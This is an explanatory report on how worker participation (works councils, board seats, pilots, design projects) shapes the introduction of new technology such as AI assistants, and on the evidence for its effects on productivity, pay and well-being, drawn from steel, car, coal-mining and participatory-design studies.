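# Worker participation in introducing new technology: effects on trust, productivity, jobs and pay

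## What it means for workers to take part in technological change

Worker participation in technological change is the involvement of employees in their employer's decisions about new machines and software. Employees may take part in person, through a union, or through a works council, a body elected by the employees of one workplace with legal rights to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to refuse consent. How much workers participate depends heavily on where they live. About 40 percent of German workers have a works council, while roughly 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States are under a union agreement, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Supporters of participation argue that workers know things about the work that managers do not, and that people more readily accept changes they helped shape. Critics argue that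 workers with power over an investment will delay it or claim its returns. Both arguments predate today's AI by decades, and much of the best evidence on them comes from studies of factories, robots and company boards.

### Four decisions in one purchase

Suppose an insurance company is about to deploy an AI assistant in its claims office, where a hundred clerks read claims, check them against the policies and write to customers. The assistant would summarise each claim, propose a payout and draft the letter.

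A rollout involves four decisions, though managers tend to speak of it as one. The first is whether to adopt a software assistant at all. The second is which system to buy, which determines what the software can do and what it records. The third is how to arrange the work: whether a clerk checks every letter, whether she may overrule the proposed payout, and whether her supervisor sees how long she took. The fourth is what happens to jobs and pay, including who keeps the savings if the office needs fewer hours of work.

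Early choices narrow later ones. If the company buys a product with no override function, it has already partly decided who controls the payout. If the finance department justified the licence fee by assuming twenty fewer clerks, the company has mostly decided to cut jobs before anyone in the office has raised the question. Workers can therefore have a real say over the seating plan, training and shift pattern, but none over what they care about most.

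### Degrees of influence

Information is the weakest form of influence. The European Union (2015), in its directive on informing and consulting employees, defines it as the employer giving data to the employees' representatives so that they can get to know the subject and examine it. The directive defines consultation as "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue" between the two sides. Neither definition includes a veto, so after consulting, the insurer can still buy the assistant that the clerks' representatives advised against.

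Codetermination is a stronger right because the employer can't act without the representatives' agreement or a ruling from the body that settles disputes. One project can involve several of these rights at once. According to the law firm Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), an employer in Germany may owe its works council information, consultation or full codetermination, depending on what the AI system does and how the employer intends to use it.

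Bargaining differs from all of these because the two sides trade. A union might accept the assistant in return for a promise of no redundancies or a share of the savings. Bargaining can cover subjects that no statute lists, but what workers get depends on how badly each side would fare without a deal.

At any of these degrees, workers can take part directly or through representatives. In direct participation, clerks join a pilot, a meeting or a design workshop. In representative participation, they act through elected representatives or a union. Clerks in a workshop know the work in detail, but the manager usually picks who attends and what is on the agenda, and a clerk who thinks the software will cost her colleagues their jobs has to say so to her own boss. Elected representatives are better placed to raise jobs and pay, though they may never have processed a claim. Kirov (2025) describes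 employer-run participation channels as now competing with unions and elected representatives, so frequent workshops may add to representation or displace it.

### Could the workers' answer have changed the decision?

That question distinguishes participation from things that resemble it. It is worded "could have" because clerks who study a plan and approve it have taken part even though nothing changed. Their answer can matter only if it comes before the decision and reaches someone who can change it. The question also has to be applied to each of the four decisions separately, as some difficult cases show.

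A suggestion box usually gives clerks no say in whether to adopt a system or which one to buy, because nobody asks them about either until the software is on their screens. It can give them a say in how the work is arranged, but only if someone has the job of reading the notes and the authority to act on them. For example, if a clerk writes that the assistant's letters confuse bereaved customers, her note could change the letters if it reaches a manager who has authority over the templates.

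It is harder to say whether test users picked by the vendor take part in the decision. Suppose the insurer has already signed the contract and the vendor invites six keen clerks to try the product. Their answers may lead the vendor to move a button, but the insurer will not return the product because of them. Since the vendor chose people likely to enjoy it, their approval is also weak evidence of what the other ninety-four clerks think. A pilot can give workers more influence if the employer is willing to drop the product, as some employers are. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and found 40 that had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 that had done so in human resources and 15 in procurement. These figures do not show whether the workers' verdict counted. For it to count, management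 would have to agree before the pilot that it could be a reason to stop.

A works council that learns of the system after the purchase has missed the first two decisions but can still affect the last two, perhaps strongly. This is common. Every company in the survey had a works council, but only 35 percent of the councils interviewed reported that management consulted them when planning new technology, while 53 percent reported taking part in its introduction. By the councils' account, the figures for employees themselves were 32 and 49 percent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack point out that companies make the key design decisions during planning. Workers in these companies also have legal backing, and the sample left out companies with fewer than 50 employees.

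A worker on the company board takes part in the largest decisions, but usually as one of a minority. German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Above 2,000 employees the share is half, but Jäger and Schoefer note that shareholders keep the tie-breaking vote. A worker director therefore cannot outvote united shareholders on an AI strategy, and a supervisory board is unlikely to discuss claims software at all. She can still persuade other directors, and she hears of plans early. Warning the clerks' union a year ahead may help the clerks more than any vote she casts. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, employers also learn how the company runs at lower levels, and workers gain financial and strategic information that they can use in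 collective bargaining.

Employees can also contribute a great deal to an AI system without having any say in it. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta at first offered no way to opt out, and that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. In June the company let people pause the recording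 for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. It suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, and it indicated that participation would be optional if recording resumed.

So at the launch, the employees' answer could not have changed anything. The pauses look like a concession to the protest, but the suspension is harder to credit to the workers because the data exposure gave Meta its own reason to stop. Even an opt-out would only let employees decide about their own keystrokes. Meta alone would still decide whether to build agents to do the work and what then happens to the jobs.

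### Automating a task and assisting a worker

Automation means that a machine or program performs a task in the worker's place, while an assisting tool helps the worker do the task faster or better. The same product can do either. For example, software that drafts letters assists a clerk who edits and signs each draft, but it automates the task if the company sends the letters unread. Whether a product automates or assists often depends more on how the company arranges the work than on what it buys, which is one reason the arrangement of work deserves more attention than it gets.

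Companies commonly want AI both to automate work and to support employees. In the 2025 German survey, nearly 80 percent of companies using AI named automation and efficiency as goals, and 57 percent named supporting employees with AI assistants, up from 42 percent a year before.

Whether a tool assists workers or automates part of their job also doesn't determine what happens to employment. A tool that helps every clerk handle a quarter more claims will leave some clerks without work if the number of claims stays the same. But a company that automates the dullest fifth of the job may keep all its clerks and clear its backlog.

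### Productivity, profit and welfare

Labour productivity is output, or value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in inputs), per worker or per hour worked. Suppose the hundred clerks settle 2,000 claims a week, or 20 each, and the assistant raises that to 25 each. The office could settle 2,500 claims with the same staff, or the original 2,000 with 80 clerks. Productivity rises by 25 percent in both cases, but in the second, 20 clerks lose their jobs.

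Executives also expect AI to raise output and reduce employment. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. For the next three years, they predicted on average that AI would raise output by 0.8 percent, reduce employment by 0.7 percent and raise productivity by 1.4 percent. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people.

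Profit can fall even when productivity rises. If a clerk costs the company €50,000 a year, employing twenty fewer clerks saves €1 million. But if the licence, integration work and extra checking cost €1.2 million, profit falls by €200,000 despite a productivity gain of a quarter.

Workers' welfare is a further thing again, since it includes pay, security, the pace of work, and whether the job is any good. Here the uses to which employers put the saved time matter a lot. Among companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, managers told Krzywdzinski and Wotschack of several uses at once:

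| Use of the productivity gain | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Improving products and eliminating errors | 82% |
| Reducing overtime | 70% |
| Creating more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Reducing work intensity | 47% |
| Reducing staff | 40% |

Some of these uses would barely show up in the usual statistics. If the clerks stop working Saturdays and settle as many claims as before, output per hour rises but output per worker stays the same. If they spend the saved time catching wrong payouts, a count of claims shows no gain. The survey relied on managers' accounts of their own conduct and did not measure how large each use was.

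### Comparing like with like

To find out whether participation changes any of these outcomes, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A common way to estimate this is difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in an affected group with how it changed in a similar, unaffected group.

In a hypothetical comparison, all of the insurer's many claims offices receive the assistant, and half also set up an elected staff committee with a say in how the clerks use it. The outcome measured is the number of claims settled per clerk per week.

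| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with a committee | 22 | 27 | +5 |
| Offices without a committee | 18 | 21 | +3 |
| Gap between them | 4 | 6 | **+2** |

Offices with committees improved by five claims, and offices without them improved by three, presumably because of the assistant. The difference-in-differences estimate of the committees' effect is therefore 5 − 3 = 2 claims. Comparing only the "after" column would give six, but a gap of four already existed before any committee met.

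That estimate assumes that the first group would also have improved by three without committees, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. If the committee offices also got better managers that spring, the estimate of two extra claims includes the managers' effect as well.

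A 1994 change in German law allows a cleaner comparison. Newly incorporated stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of supervisory board seats, while existing ones still did. Jäger and Schoefer, with Jörg Heining, compared wages at stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the cut-off date. To cancel out any effect of company age, they subtracted the corresponding wage gap among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The estimated effect on wages was close to zero, and they could rule out an effect larger than about 4 percent.

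Without such a design, comparisons between firms with and without participation can mislead because the firms also differ in many other ways, which economists call the selection problem. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* with Norwegian records for 2004 to 2014. People in firms with a worker on the board earned about 16 percent more per hour than people in other firms. The gap shrank to about 2 percent after the economists adjusted for observable characteristics of the workers, their firms and their co-workers. The firms differed mainly in size. About 3 percent of workers in firms with fewer than 30 employees had a representative on the board, compared with nearly 80 percent in firms with more than 200.

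The researchers then followed workers who changed jobs. Those who moved into a firm with board representation gained 4.3 percent in pay relative to former colleagues who moved between firms without it, and those who moved out lost 3.4 percent relative to colleagues who moved between firms that had it. The higher pay was therefore tied to the firm rather than to the kind of person who worked there. But when a firm gained a worker director for the first time, its employees' pay did not noticeably change. At 30 employees, the size at which Norwegian workers can first demand a seat, the share of firms with a worker director jumped but pay did not. Larger and more unionised firms pay more, and they also tend to have workers on their boards. A board seat can therefore help a worker identify a better-paying employer, but requiring firms to have one would probably not raise pay.

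Studies of participation and AI face the same selection problem. Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*, reports OECD figures showing that 20 percent of all firms use AI, compared with 52 percent of those with 250 or more employees. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. In the German survey, cooperative relations between management and works council were somewhat more common in larger companies. Size and good management could therefore make participation, AI and decent working conditions appear together even if none of them caused another. Cazes, writing for the OECD, cites European data showing that, among firms that adopt AI-related technology, working conditions are better where workers have some form of representation. But the data cover a single point in time, and the better conditions may have come first. Selection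 can also make participation look harmful. If workers organise because they expect cuts, participation will appear to have caused them.

Better-designed studies of AI are only beginning. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project started in November 2025 and runs until September 2028. It combines German company records with new employer surveys to trace how works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt. Its researchers describe the subject as "largely unstudied".

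## High-involvement management and its effect on productivity

High-involvement management means running a workplace so that front-line workers make or shape decisions. The organisational psychologist Edward Lawler popularised the term in a 1986 book of that name, which describes four things an employer must give these workers. Power is the authority to decide, such as a claims clerk's authority to overrule the payout that the AI assistant proposes. Information means knowing how the office is doing, including its costs and errors. Knowledge is the training to understand that information and act on it. Rewards tie part of a worker's pay or prospects to the results. Lawler and David Bowen later wrote empowerment as the product of the four, so if any one is missing, there is no empowerment. For example, a clerk who may overrule the software but never learns which payouts turned out wrong has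 little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

Management thinkers began to promote high-involvement techniques in the early 1980s, according to IZA World of Labor's *High involvement management and employee well-being*, though some of them, such as incentive pay, are centuries old. Until then, many American factories had relied on narrow jobs, promotion by seniority and close supervision by foremen. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) links the spread of the newer practices to the attention managers and the press gave to Japanese companies and to new non-union American ones.

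Researchers often confuse high-involvement management with related ideas such as the high-performance work system. That is a wider set of personnel practices meant to raise performance, including hiring tests, appraisals and performance pay, and it may give workers no say. Wood, a professor of management at the University of Leicester, argues that the two rest on different theories. In the performance-system view, the practices themselves produce the results, and using more of them is better. In the involvement view, managers commit to involving workers as a principle and choose practices to fit it. The principle also guides them in a crisis, so when demand falls they might cut hours or offer extra training instead of laying people off. Wood also separates involvement in one's own job from involvement in the wider organisation. The first could let a clerk decide how to check the assistant's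 letters, but only the second could give the clerk a say in whether to buy the assistant.

High-commitment management aims to build loyalty through job security, shared bonuses and fewer status barriers between managers and workers, but workers can be loyal to a company that never consults them. Lean production, which Toyota pioneered, runs a factory with very small buffers of spare parts, repair space and extra staff. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, explain that it needs involved workers because, without a stock of spare parts, a fault can stop the whole plant, so the people on the line must be able to find and fix it. Teams in lean plants write and revise the detailed instructions for their own jobs. But engineering requirements determine the production level, so workers have far more say over how they work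 than over how fast.

### Why one practice alone may achieve little

Advocates claim that these practices work as a bundle. Economists express the idea as complementarity: two practices are complements when each raises the return on the other. Let f(A, B) be an office's output, where 1 means that the employer has adopted a practice and 0 means that it has not. Then A and B are complements if

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) > f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

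The left side is the gain from adding A when B is already present, and the right side is the gain from adding A without B. For practices that come in degrees, such as hours of training, the matching condition is a positive mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂A∂B > 0.

Suppose the claims office is considering weekly meetings where clerks propose improvements, and a guarantee that nobody will lose their job as a result. The invented figures below are claims settled per week.

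| | No job guarantee | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No meetings | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly meetings | 2,010 | 2,150 |

The meetings add 10 claims without the guarantee and 150 with it, so the complementarity is 140 claims. Suppose the meetings cost as much as the office earns on 50 claims, and the guarantee costs as much as it earns on 40. Either practice alone would lose the office the earnings on 40 claims, so a manager who tried them one at a time would reject both, even though together they would gain the office the earnings on 60.

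The reasoning behind this example, which Ichniowski and Shaw summarise, comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Employees know things about production that managers do not, and problem-solving teams can draw that knowledge out. But workers worry that a good idea will lead to them or a colleague losing a job, so teams need job security to work well. Job security is more useful if workers can move between tasks, which requires training. Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear make a separate argument about group bonuses. Each worker is tempted to let the others do the work that earns the bonus, so it works better alongside careful hiring and regular meetings in which colleagues can see who is contributing.

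Supporters of the bundle claim can blame any failure on a missing practice. To test the claim, researchers have to say beforehand which practices belong together and then check whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

### Steel finishing lines

The most careful test comes from American steel mills. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, studied one kind of finishing line, which unrolls a coil of thin steel, treats it and rolls it up again. Most of these lines have seven or eight operators, and the machinery is much the same everywhere. The researchers visited 45 of the country's roughly 60 such lines and interviewed managers, workers and union representatives. Thirty-six lines supplied operating records, providing 2,190 monthly observations from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s.

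They measured productivity by uptime, the share of scheduled time that the line ran, which averaged about 92 percent. The practices fell into four systems. The estimates below, from Ichniowski and Shaw, show how many percentage points of uptime each added compared with the traditional system.

| System | Share of lines, January 1992 | Comparing all lines | Same line, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
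| Traditional, with none of the main new practices | 17% | baseline | baseline |
| Regular communication, plus formal teams with few participants | 42% | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Regular training and wide participation in teams | 31% | +3.6 | +3.5 |
| All the new practices, including job security | 11% | +6.2 | no estimate |

Because the equipment is so expensive, a few points of uptime are worth a lot. Using one line's cost data, the researchers estimated that moving from the traditional system to the full one gained about $173,000 a month, after subtracting the direct costs of the practices. On their plant tours, they found that the extra uptime tended to come from operators watching the line more closely and suggesting improvements. Later work on the same lines, reviewed in *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009), found that workers in the innovative lines also talked to each other much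 more about solving problems. Ichniowski and colleagues found that adopting a single practice on its own had no effect on productivity.

The before-and-after column is more persuasive because it compares each line with itself, with the same equipment and workers. It is blank for the full system because no line switched to that system during the study. Only about four of the 36 lines had the full system in 1992, and newer plants were considerably more likely to have it. The evidence that some participation is better than none is therefore stronger than the evidence for the full system's effect, the largest in the table.

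Ichniowski and Shaw argue that few lines had adopted the practices, despite their benefits, because switching is difficult. Supervisors used to giving orders have to learn to run teams. Workers must make the effort to learn new ways of working, and they may doubt that they will stay long enough to benefit or suspect that the reorganisation will end in layoffs. The older lines that did change had often faced a threat of closure, and new managers frequently arrived at the same time.

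*Insider Econometrics* also describes a study by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw of 34 production lines in minimills, which melt scrap into steel bars. Problem-solving teams raised productivity more on lines making complex products than on lines making simple ones, such as plain reinforcing bar, where teams have few problems to solve. Every line making the most complex products had adopted teams, compared with 23 percent of the lines making the simplest ones.

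None of these mills used anything like the AI systems of 2026, but the findings suggest where involvement might raise productivity with AI. An assistant that handles unusual claims will probably make mistakes that clerks notice before managers do, while one that sorts post into two piles gives clerks less to improve. The steel results could be too optimistic for AI, because a mill operator can often adjust the machine in front of her, whereas the insurer may have to wait for the vendor to change the software. The argument about job security also applies. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms, and clerks who know that their employer expects this have reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

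### Car assembly plants

A Massachusetts Institute of Technology motor vehicle programme study of car factories around the world reached a similar conclusion. MacDuffie and Krafcik report results for 62 plants making mass-market cars. They measured productivity as the hours of work needed to do a standard set of tasks, adjusted for the size of the car and its options. For quality, they counted only defects that an assembly plant can affect, such as badly fitting panels and poor paint.

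The researchers scored each plant on how lean it was, based on its use of buffers and its personnel policies. The personnel part of the score covered teams, job rotation, training, performance-related pay and the number of workers' suggestions that managers put into effect. The overall score had a correlation of −0.59 with hours per car and −0.63 with defects, which means that leaner plants tended to build cars in fewer hours and with fewer defects. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship.) Buffers and personnel policies contributed about equally to the link with productivity, but personnel policies contributed more to the link with quality. The researchers suggest that plants may be able to save money by cutting buffers without making the organisational changes that improve quality.

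They also argued that lean organisation and automation work best together, but their averages support this less clearly than their summary suggests. Plants with little automation took an average of 41 hours per car under mass production and 35 under lean production, while highly automated plants took 30 and 22. Automation was therefore associated with a saving of 11 hours in mass-production plants and 13 in lean ones. For defects per 100 vehicles, the improvements were 25 and 24, which shows no complementarity in absolute terms. In percentage terms, the saving in hours was larger in lean plants (37 percent, against 27 percent in mass-production plants), but all these comparisons are shaky because very few plants combined lean production with low automation.

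MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, tested the claim more formally with data on 62 plants from the 1989–90 survey. Interactions between the bundles of practices predicted performance better than the bundles did separately. This supports complementarity, though the data cover the industry at only one point in time. The six plants that were outstanding on both productivity and quality, four in Japan and two in North America, all belonged to Japanese companies. Those companies surely differed from their rivals in other ways, including how they designed cars and dealt with suppliers.

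### Companies across the economy

Steel and cars are unusual industries, so researchers also looked for the same pattern in large samples of companies. Huselid (1995) sent a questionnaire to the senior personnel manager of 3,452 publicly traded American firms, and 968 sent back usable answers. He compared the use of 13 practices with the firms' financial results, holding constant size, industry, union coverage and other characteristics. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between firms) in the use of the practices corresponded to:

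- annual staff turnover 1.3 percentage points lower, from an average of about 18 percent
- sales per employee $27,044 higher, or nearly 16 percent
- annual profit per employee, measured as cash flow, $3,814 higher

These are very large effects for personnel policy. But sales per employee is a rough measure of productivity, because a company can raise it by buying parts that its own workers used to make. Huselid also expected firms to do better when their practices fitted together, but found only modest evidence that they did.

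In 2006, James Combs and colleagues pooled 92 studies in *How Much Do High-Performance Work Practices Matter?* and estimated a correlation of 0.20 between the practices and organisational performance, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in performance between organisations. The correlation was stronger for systems of practices than for single ones, as the bundle theory predicts, and stronger in manufacturing than in services. The weaker result for services matters when applying this research to AI, because much of the work that AI now affects takes place in offices.

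The results are weaker in studies designed to account for differences between firms. Cappelli and Neumark (2001), in *Do "High-Performance" Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?*, used a nationally representative sample of American workplaces, with data from before the practices became common. They found that practices which transfer power to employees raised labour costs per employee, but the evidence that they also raised productivity was statistically weak. The practices had little effect on output per dollar spent on labour.

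Output per dollar of labour cost may matter more to a company than output per worker. If output per worker and labour cost per worker both rise by 5 percent, the employer gets no more for each dollar it pays. But the workers may well be better off, and the employer is no worse off. Cappelli and Neumark conclude that firms can choose to pay more without necessarily harming their competitiveness. That could encourage someone who wants workers to have a say for its own sake, but not a manager looking for a cheap way to raise profits.

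In *How to Compete* (2001), Sandra Black and Lisa Lynch used a nationally representative sample of American businesses and found that how a workplace implemented a practice mattered more for productivity than whether it had adopted one. Unionised plants that combined joint decision-making with incentive pay were more productive than comparable non-union plants, while those with traditional labour relations were less productive.

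The steel study and the national surveys may both be right. Uptime matters a great deal on a costly machine that runs continuously, and the steel researchers spent days at each site finding out what "team" meant there. A national survey averages over workplaces where teams redesign the work and workplaces where they meet once a quarter. If the practices are complements, surveys should also show weak results, because many employers adopt only part of the system. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1999) compared American and Japanese steel lines and found that most of the American plants had one or two features of the Japanese system.

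### Do good results pay for the practices?

Profitable firms can more easily afford training, bonuses and job guarantees, so good performance might be a cause of these practices rather than a result. Old-fashioned management also tends to survive in struggling industries. Ichniowski (1990), in *Human Resource Management Systems and the Performance of U.S. Manufacturing Businesses*, found the traditional "union-style" system only in unionised businesses in declining industries and in very old non-union businesses that were performing poorly. A simple comparison would therefore attribute to the newer practices the benefits of being in healthier industries.

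Huselid tried to deal with reverse causation by relating the practices to the following year's profits, and the results were only slightly weaker. But this does not help much, because companies that are profitable one year tend to be profitable the next. David Guest and colleagues ran a stricter test on 366 British companies in 2003. Firms that used more of the practices had lower staff turnover and higher profit per employee, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for earlier performance. George Saridakis and colleagues later pooled only studies that followed firms over time (2017) and did find a positive relationship, so the objection does not rule out an effect on performance, though it suggests that the simple correlations overstate it.

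The steel lines are better evidence against the idea that firms adopt these practices out of spare profits, since many of the older lines adopted them because they were in danger of closing. Their uptime then rose with the same workers and equipment. However, new managers could have improved the lines in several ways at once. Ichniowski and Shaw looked for other changes that might explain the gains and reported none, but a site visit can't rule out every such change.

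### How much involvement the studies measure

Wood's review of the literature found that studies often use measures that conflate involvement with performance management or leave involvement out altogether, which makes it hard to tell which of the two produced the better results.

Huselid's study produced one of the most famous results in this literature, but it provides very little evidence on whether giving workers a say makes them more productive. Only one of its 13 questions was about participation programmes such as quality circles, in which workers meet to solve production problems. Huselid grouped the practices into two scales. The skills and organisation scale included that question, while the motivation scale consisted mostly of appraisals, merit pay and promotion on merit. When he used both scales together to explain sales per employee, only the motivation scale was statistically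 significant. The skills scale did better in explaining profits as a return on capital.

The steel and car studies measure participation more directly, through the share of workers in problem-solving teams and the number of suggestions that managers acted on. But participation is still only one of many practices in those studies, and because the practices are complementary, the gain cannot be divided among them. In the claims office example, the 140 extra claims cannot be divided between the meetings and the guarantee. To isolate the effect of voice, researchers need to vary voice alone, as some randomised trials have done.

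### Working smarter or working harder

Productivity can rise because workers solve problems or because they work harder. The American labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter argued in *Choosing Sides* (1988) that lean factories relied heavily on making people work harder, through a system they called "management by stress". In their account, managers cut spare time and staff until something goes wrong, fix the weak spot, and then tighten the system again.

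MacDuffie and Krafcik describe much the same mechanism with approval. They write that buffers hide problems, and that removing the buffers creates a continuing incentive to solve those problems. They also mention that workers under mass production could make their day easier by tricking the industrial engineer into allowing too much time for a task. In a lean plant, the team itself writes the instructions and keeps improving them. Workers who participate therefore reveal, among other things, where the slack is, and they may lose that slack as a result. This gives them a reason to want influence over pace as well as method.

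The objection applies more to hours per car, which can fall because people move faster, than to uptime on a steel line. The steel line's machine runs at its own speed and the gain comes from fewer stoppages, although constant watchfulness can be tiring too. John Godard, a Canadian industrial relations scholar, argued in 2004 that advocates had overstated the benefits and neglected the conflict of interest between employers and workers. His earlier survey of Canadian workers had found that moderate use of the practices was associated with a greater sense of belonging and empowerment, but these benefits shrank or reversed where employers used the practices most intensively.

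Psychologists' standard demand–control model holds that work causes stress when it demands a lot and leaves the worker little control. High-involvement management can raise both demands and control, so its effect on well-being could go either way. British data linking employees to their employers fit the model. According to IZA World of Labor, well-being was lower where demands were higher, but control over the job weakened that relationship. French research found more mental strain in workplaces with high-involvement practices, though not more accidents. Results were worse at the large German steel company studied in *The Hidden Costs of High-Performance Work Practices* (Frick, Goetzen and Simmons, 2013), where IZA World of Labor reports that bonuses for team production increased absenteeism and made accidents more frequent and more severe. A team bonus adds pressure without necessarily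 adding control, so this is evidence more against team bonuses, a common part of high-involvement management, than against giving workers a say.

Selection complicates these findings as well, because demanding jobs may attract healthier and more capable people. To address this, Finnish researchers linked a 2003 survey of working life to official records of respondents' earnings, unemployment and layoffs going back to 1990. Workers in high-involvement jobs earned about 20 percent more than otherwise similar workers, and roughly a fifth of that premium disappeared after the researchers accounted for work histories. More capable people were more likely to hold such jobs. With similar adjustments, high-involvement workers were still more satisfied and less tired, and they had fewer accidents. The researchers could not remove every difference in ability or personality. Other countries also may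 not get the same results, because cooperation between employers and employees is unusually common in Finland.

In the otherwise favourable Finnish evidence, workers with performance pay or employer-provided training took more short spells of sick leave. The researchers attribute this to more demanding work and to trained colleagues being able to cover for one another, so that a day's absence costs the employer little. A company may therefore profit from running a tight schedule and accepting that some staff will occasionally be too tired to come in.

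## Designing the work and the technology together

Research on high-involvement management is usually about how to organise the people who run machinery that has already been chosen. Sociotechnical design also covers the choice of machinery, because it treats a machine and the organisation of work around it as one system. On this view, an employer who chooses the machine first and fits the jobs to it afterwards may do worse than one who plans both together.

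The idea comes from British coal mining. Eric Trist, a psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied the change from hand working to the mechanised longwall method in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951). Under the older method, two or three men who had chosen each other did the whole job at their own short stretch of coal. The longwall method spread about forty men along a much longer face and divided the job between three shifts, with one cutting the coal, another moving the conveyor and a third loading. Each man did one task and depended on men he rarely saw. Bad work on one shift left problems for the next, and the miners responded by blaming one another, staying at home and settling for low output.

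Trist and Bamforth did not want the mines to return to mining by hand. The machinery required certain tasks in a certain order, but managers had chosen to give each task to a separate group. The study led to the principle of joint optimisation, which means designing the technical and social sides of production together, with neither subordinate to the other.

### Two crews on similar coal faces

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 multiskilled men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts under a system they had devised themselves.

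| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time lost to disruption and extra work | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20% | 8% |
| Weeks before the face first lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Tons per worker per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the lost time on the conventional face went to work that one group had made for another. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the loaders to dig out. The loaders left an average of 11 percent of the coal behind, and nobody objected because management paid the next shift extra to clear it. The composite team had no reason to create work for itself, and a shift that finished early started on the next task. Supervisors settled pay using a list of 170 items on the conventional face, compared with seven on the composite face, where one of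 the three shift managers turned out to be unnecessary.

The composite face also had thicker coal and better haulage. Its output was about 51 percent higher, but the lead was about 22 percent when output was measured against what each face could have produced. Trist and colleagues accept that comparing one face of each kind can show the direction of the effect but not its size. The faces also differed in pay as well as organisation, since up to 42 percent of the composite team's possible earnings depended on the output of the whole face. The 22 percent lead therefore reflects teamwork, rotation and shared pay together.

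A second comparison, which held more things constant, involved two composite crews working next to each other in the same pit under the same pay agreement. One crew rotated freely, while the men in the other mostly kept to one main task. The rotating crew extracted 2 to 3 percent more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. When conditions worsened and the work became heavier, absence rose only in the other crew. Rotation alone therefore seems to have had a real but much smaller effect.

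### Metalworkers and typesetters as designers

The composite miners decided how to arrange the work, but they had no say over which cutting machine to buy. Scandinavian unions wanted influence over the technology too. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study computerised planning and control from the employees' perspective. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the study as the first major research project that a Norwegian union had run without employers. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* traces what became known as participatory design to work that began in 1970 in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories.

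The Norwegian project mainly produced knowledge rather than software. *Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996) explains that the researchers moved from observing to working with the union's local clubs on changes the members wanted. Norwegian workers later elected shop stewards specifically for computer systems. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark, and the Danish one led to a week-long course that taught up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years. Participants spent much of the course planning what their own local union should do next.

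The unions learned from these projects that having a say in how a system is used matters little if the system leaves few choices. The research programme for their next project, UTOPIA, described existing technology as increasingly "an insurmountable barrier" to what unions wanted from work (quoted in Lundin 2011, *Designing Democracy*). So the unions decided to design an alternative themselves.

The UTOPIA project began in 1981, when newspapers were replacing manual page make-up with computers. Göransdotter (2024) explains that employers saw a chance to give skilled typesetters' work to cheaper, unskilled staff. A 1976 Swedish law required employers to negotiate such changes, but negotiators needed to know what to ask for, so the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with computer scientists and social researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus. About fifteen people took part, and two Swedish public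 bodies provided most of the money.

At first the designers and typographers could hardly talk to each other. In *Utopian epistles*, Ehn (2025) recalls that he and the other designers could learn typographers' words such as "galley" and "spread" without understanding the work, while flowcharts meant nothing to the typographers. So the team built a mock-up of the future office out of junk, with a cardboard box for a laser printer, wooden mice, and projected slides for screens. A typesetter could then pretend to lay out a page on equipment that did not yet exist, and stop when something was wrong. The group also used waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing the work.

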